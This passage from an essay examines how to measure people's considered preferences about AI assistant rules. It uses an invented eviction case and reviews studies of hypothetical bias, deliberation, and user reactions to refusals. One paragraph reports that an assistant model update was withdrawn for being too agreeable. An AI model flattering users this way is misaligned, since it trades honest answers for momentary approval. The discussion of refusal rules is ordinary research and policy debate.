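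Even a well-founded change of view may fade once people go home. The chatbot forum and DeliberationBench compared answers from before and after the discussion, so they can't show what people thought months later. Organisers and supporters of deliberation tend to assume that changes last. The lab hopes its 2025 forum will provide "durable steers", and Nelson, in *What Do We Want From AI?*, writes that considered positions are less prone to rapid change, but neither offers data on this.

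If many respondents return to their first answer, the researcher should find out why. Respondents may have forgotten how long the eviction would take. If so, a short reminder of the facts, without the arguments, should bring back their second answer, which a company could reasonably treat as their informed view. If the reminder makes no difference, they may have given the second answer because they gave way to the group, or they may have reconsidered and decided that their first answer was right.

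### What counts as failing

Respondents are not at fault if their second answer differs from their first. If a respondent learns that delay will add to Dana's debt and switches to "help with a warning", her first answer has failed the test, and her second may be better. She gave the second answer knowing the facts and the opposing reasons, so the third answer only has to test whether it lasts over time.

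Someone can sit through a discussion without listening, so keeping the same answer afterwards isn't enough to pass the test. The researcher should also ask a few factual questions about the case and have each respondent write the best reason against their own answer. People who hold the opposing view can then judge, without knowing who wrote the reason, whether it represents their position fairly.

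| Three answers | What else the respondent shows | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Help, help, help | Knows the facts and can state the landlords' case fairly | A considered view |
| Help, help, help | Can't give any reason for refusing | A stable answer, but not shown to be considered |
| Help, warning, warning | Says she had overlooked the growing debt | The first answer failed, and the second is considered |
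| Help, refuse, help | Knows the facts but can't explain either change | No considered view shown |
| Help, refuse, help | Knows the facts and says each time that the choice is very close | A considered view that the choice is close |

These judgements are less certain than they look in the table. Some people reason well but explain themselves badly, so a test that relies on written explanations will favour people who write easily. Letting respondents answer aloud would help, as would asking them to pick the strongest opposing reason from a list.

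Researchers can apply a simpler standard to a whole survey, one that doesn't require judging anyone's explanation. A one-shot result fails if people who deliberate answer clearly differently from the control group and the difference persists at the third answer. In the invented example, the 60% support for drafting Dana's document fails because two months later support was still 13 points lower among people who had deliberated. If the two groups had stayed close, a company could be more confident that the 60% did not depend on people's ignorance of the facts or of the other side's reasons.

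## Comparing hypothetical choices with real ones

Suppose a respondent passes every test so far. She says on three different days that an assistant should refuse to help a tenant delay an eviction if the tenant has no legal defence. She knows the facts and can put the tenant's case fairly. A year later she loses her job, falls four months behind on her own rent and asks an assistant to draft papers to delay her eviction. When it refuses, she is furious and tries another assistant.

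This did not show in her survey answers because her situation was much the same each time, with her rent paid and nothing depending on what she chose. Repeating a question averages out slips and moods, which differ between sessions, but not the effect of the imaginary setting, which stays the same. If 60% of people choose "refuse" in a survey and only 40% would choose it when it mattered, ten more sessions will only produce a more precise estimate of the 60%. A study can therefore find near-perfect response stability and still have a large hypothetical bias.

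*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives some reasons to expect such a bias: described situations are simpler than real ones, and people's intentions predict their behaviour less well when the personal risk is high or they have little control. Someone about to lose her home faces high risk and has little control.

### A rule for everyone and a reply for oneself

The woman's anger doesn't prove that her survey answers were biased. In the survey, she chose which rule assistants should follow for everyone, whereas a year later she wanted a particular reply for herself. She can sincerely hold both preferences. She may think that landlords shouldn't lose months of rent to delays that AI helps tenants obtain, and still want a delay herself because she has nowhere to go.

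"What should the assistant do?" can lead respondents to answer different questions of the two, because some will think about a rule while others imagine being Dana. Each question also has an imagined and a real version.

| | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for everyone | She says in a survey which rule assistants should follow | She helps choose a rule that a company will apply |
| Reply for oneself | She says what she would want if she were the tenant | She accepts, rejects or works around a reply she needs |

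Hypothetical bias is a difference between a person's answers to the hypothetical and real versions of the same question. A difference between the rule the respondent endorses and the reply she wants is a conflict between two of her preferences. Comparing her survey answer with her later anger confuses this conflict with hypothetical bias. The researcher should also have asked what reply she would want if she were the tenant. If she had said "help", she would have predicted her own reaction correctly.

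### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

In six online surveys of Americans, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but were less willing to buy one. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy different cars. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people.

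In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, including one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people. They gave that option a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable they were with other cars working that way, but only 33 when they said what they would buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if other people's cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is tempted by a car that protects her. Assistants could face a similar problem. If one company's assistant refuses to delay evictions and another's agrees, tenants will use the second. The first company would lose users by following the rule most people endorse, even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

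A law could remove the temptation, but in the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Someone may similarly think assistants ought to refuse Dana but oppose forcing every company to make them refuse. A survey should ask about these two views separately.

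All these answers, including those about buying, were hypothetical, so the surveys show that people's stated preferences conflict but can't measure hypothetical bias. Someone who rates her chance of buying at 19 might buy the car anyway if it were cheap and she never thought about the crash settings. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the large gap in the sixth survey reflects opinion on a very new issue and may not last.

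### Mice, volunteers and electric shocks

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers have to present the same choice as real to some people and as imaginary to others. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) did this with students in Belgium. In the laboratory, 192 students saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in twenty seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

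Of the students who imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the shock where it was, compared with 16% of those who faced the choice in the laboratory. Most students in both groups chose to redirect the shock, so a survey would have correctly identified the more popular choice but underestimated its support by 18 percentage points.

Some of this gap may have other causes. The researchers don't report assigning students to the two groups at random, and those who imagined the choice had just answered ten similar dilemmas, while the laboratory group had answered them a week or two earlier. The laboratory group also had some doubt that the choice was real. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they gave an average of 55%. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because they had already seen the timer run out with no shock. Leaving out the most sceptical students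 didn't change the main results.

The study also tested whether people's answers to the ten dilemmas predicted their choice about the mice. The answers significantly predicted the imagined choice (an odds ratio of 2.14) but not the real one (1.35). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". But Evans and Brandt (2019) found that the difference between the two results wasn't significant. Based on the reported figures, the 95% interval for the real choice is roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small for this comparison and called it "far from conclusive".

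A newer, much larger experiment suggests that that conclusion was too pessimistic. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether a real, painful shock would go to two human volunteers or to a third instead. According to the abstract, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" these decisions. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an article for general readers, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Hypothetical answers seem to help predict what people will do, but not well enough to rely on for any one person.

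Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision didn't predict the second. This can be true even though two thirds of people repeated their choice. If about 79% of people chose one of the options in each round, two unrelated decisions would match two thirds of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be zero, and the answers would look like random error. But many of those who switched were following a steady principle, that the same people shouldn't suffer twice.

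These experiments don't give researchers a correction to apply to Dana's case. In the mouse experiment, people were more willing to cause harm when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, and the harm spared a larger number of mice. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, also found people more willing to harm others when the choice was real, but in that study they did it for money. Participants in all these studies decided what they would do to a victim, whereas someone choosing a rule for an assistant decides what software will later do to people she will never meet.

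### Swiss votes

A referendum is a closer parallel because voters choose a rule or policy for everyone. Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) compared survey experiments with actual Swiss votes. According to *International climate adaptation assistance*, a later survey experiment in Switzerland, validation work shows that conjoint experiments closely replicate the outcomes of popular votes. This suggests that hypothetical bias can be small when people choose a policy rather than an action of their own, which is encouraging for surveys that ask about rules.

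The Swiss evidence is weaker support for a survey about Dana. A survey can match the total of a vote even if it gets individual answers wrong. Swiss voters are also used to deciding public questions, whereas hardly anyone has chosen a rule for an AI assistant. A vote also doesn't show whether the people who backed a rule will accept it when it inconveniences them.

### How users react to refusals

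*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what people want when they are using an assistant. In the experiment, 599 Americans saw eighteen questions with replies from an AI system. Some replies were correct, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

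Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Refusals without a reason received an average satisfaction rating of about 1.2. When refusals were rare, adding a short reason (that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information) raised the average to 1.9. When refusals were more frequent, adding a reason made no significant difference.

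Nahar and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a wrong answer to none, but their participants never chose between the two. Participants also didn't know for certain which answers were wrong. Judging by the reported averages, they rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5 and that of correct answers at about 3.9. They may have preferred an answer that could be right to no answer, which is fairly reasonable when nothing depends on the answer.

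The refusals also differed from the one Dana might receive. The system claimed that it couldn't answer a factual question, and the researchers left out polarising topics. Dana's assistant could draft the document but would decline because of the landlords. She might find that more insulting than an admission of ignorance, or easier to respect.

One result does bear on the difference between judging a rule and judging a single reply. People disliked the individual refusals but, except for those with a strong need for definite answers, they rated the systems that refused about as highly overall as the one that never did. A company would conclude from ratings of single replies alone that it should refuse less, but would see no problem if it looked only at overall ratings.

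Ratings of single replies have misled OpenAI. In April 2025, it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable, and said it would rely less on short-term feedback. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* uses this case to argue that people may want neutral political answers on reflection but enjoy agreeable ones in the moment. The argument is plausible, but the research it cites only weakly supports it, because both Democrats and Republicans liked the neutral answers best.

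### Telling an agent what to do, or showing it

An assistant might do better to learn from people's choices than from what they say, if the two can differ. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with 267 Americans in *Should I State or Should I Show?* Participants chose one lottery from each of thirteen pairs and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Then they made thirteen similar choices themselves. One decision, either their own or an agent's, determined a real bonus.

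| What the agent received | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's thirteen earlier choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions. Participants were poor judges of which agent served them better. When one agent did better, 56% had picked it, which isn't significantly more than half.

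It is hard to tell how good 74% is because Ellis and Huang didn't repeat any pair exactly. The 80% agreement in OpenAI's survey is hard to judge for the same reason. If people were as consistent as they were about the contested kidney pairs, even a perfect agent would match only about 89% of their choices.

The lotteries affected only the chooser's own money, so the experiment was about what people wanted for themselves. It gives a company some reason to infer a user's taste in risk, or perhaps in layovers, from what she does, but no reason to infer the rule she endorses. An assistant that learned from the behaviour of the woman who fell behind on her rent would learn to help tenants delay, although she might think that assistants in general shouldn't.

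Someone also has to decide what happens when a user's instructions and past choices conflict. Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information. When the two pointed to different lotteries, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one running on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Users may not realise that two assistants given the same information about them can handle such conflicts differently.

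### Giving the answer consequences

A researcher can test for hypothetical bias in the choice of a rule by giving the choice real consequences. She could arrange for a tenants' advice service to run an assistant for a month under a rule taken from the survey. She would tell a random half of the respondents about this and tell the other half that the question is hypothetical. With 500 people in each half, she could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points between the two halves.

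If the service adopts the majority's choice, one answer among 500 will rarely change the result. Drawing one respondent at random and applying that person's rule would be better. Each respondent has only a small chance of being drawn, but has no reason to name any rule except the one they prefer.

When choices have real consequences, the researcher can offer only rules that the service would be willing to use anyway, because she can't let a survey decide whether an actual tenant loses her home. That probably excludes a flat refusal. Money is easier to arrange. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point to their own earlier experiments with real stakes, some of which determined which children received donated meals. Bostyn and Roets object that the children gained meals whatever participants chose, and people may treat a withheld benefit differently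 from a harm. Splitting a donation between a tenants' charity and a landlords' association would measure whom respondents want to help rather than what they think an assistant should do. The bonuses in DeepMind's veil experiments did depend on the assistant's rule, but only in a game.

If the two halves give similar answers, the imaginary setting probably isn't distorting the choice of rule much, at least at these stakes. If they differ, the answers with real consequences aren't necessarily better, because some people may choose the most cautious rule for fear of being responsible for a bad outcome. The comparison also doesn't show how respondents will react when the rule applies to them.

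### Using the assistant and answering again

To find out whether people's hypothetical choices match their real ones, a researcher has to let them use an assistant that follows a rule. Before the trial, she asks which rule they endorse for everyone and, separately, which reply they would want if the request were their own. She then randomly assigns half of them an assistant that follows the rule they endorsed, and the other half an assistant that follows a different rule. The assistant tells users when the rule affects a reply and lets them set it aside for that request. The researcher counts how often people set the rule aside, reword the request or give up.

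Few people face eviction in a given month, so the rule should cover a wider class of requests, such as requests for help delaying an obligation to someone else. If one user in ten makes such a request during the trial, 1,000 users will produce about 100 cases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people endorsed "redirect" for everyone and then made a request of their own to which the rule applied. Before the trial, 50 of them said they would want the assistant to draft the document in their own case. In the trial, 60 set the rule aside, so the imagined answers about their own case were only ten points too low overall. Comparing the 60 with the 100 who endorsed the rule would suggest a much larger hypothetical bias, because it leaves out the 50 who had already said they would want an exception.

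Afterwards, the researcher asks both questions again. Suppose 45 of the 60 people who set the rule aside still endorse it for everyone. These 45 people have two conflicting preferences, and the trial gives no reason to call either false. The other 15 no longer endorse the rule. They may have learned how it can hurt a person in trouble, or changed their principle to excuse what they did. They may also have switched at random, since about the same share changed their answers in the earlier example about Dana. As in the test of deliberation, the researcher needs a control group that only answers the questions twice.

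She should also ask people why their answers changed. A user who has already put off one creditor may accept a refusal the next time because she thinks the creditor has waited long enough, much as the participants who watched the shocks chose to spread the pain. Her next request would then get a different answer even though her rule hadn't changed.

Stability in Rawls's sense depends on whether people who live under a rule come to support it. Asking people again after they have used the AI comes closer to measuring this than any repeated survey. A month is a short time for support to develop, though, and people who volunteer for a month-long trial may be unusually patient with AI. The researcher could ask again after six months and find out whether people left the trial because of the rule.

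The trial also leaves out the landlords. A rule that protects them works partly by frustrating tenants, so we should expect users to complain even if the rule is good. The researcher could ask landlords and other creditors how the assistant's replies affected them, but she would still have to decide how to weigh their answers against the users'. It makes sense to give a user the reply she wants when it affects only her, as with a blunt summary of her own medical results. But helping Dana could cost a retired couple several months' rent, and knowing that tenants in her position want help doesn't settle whether they should get it.
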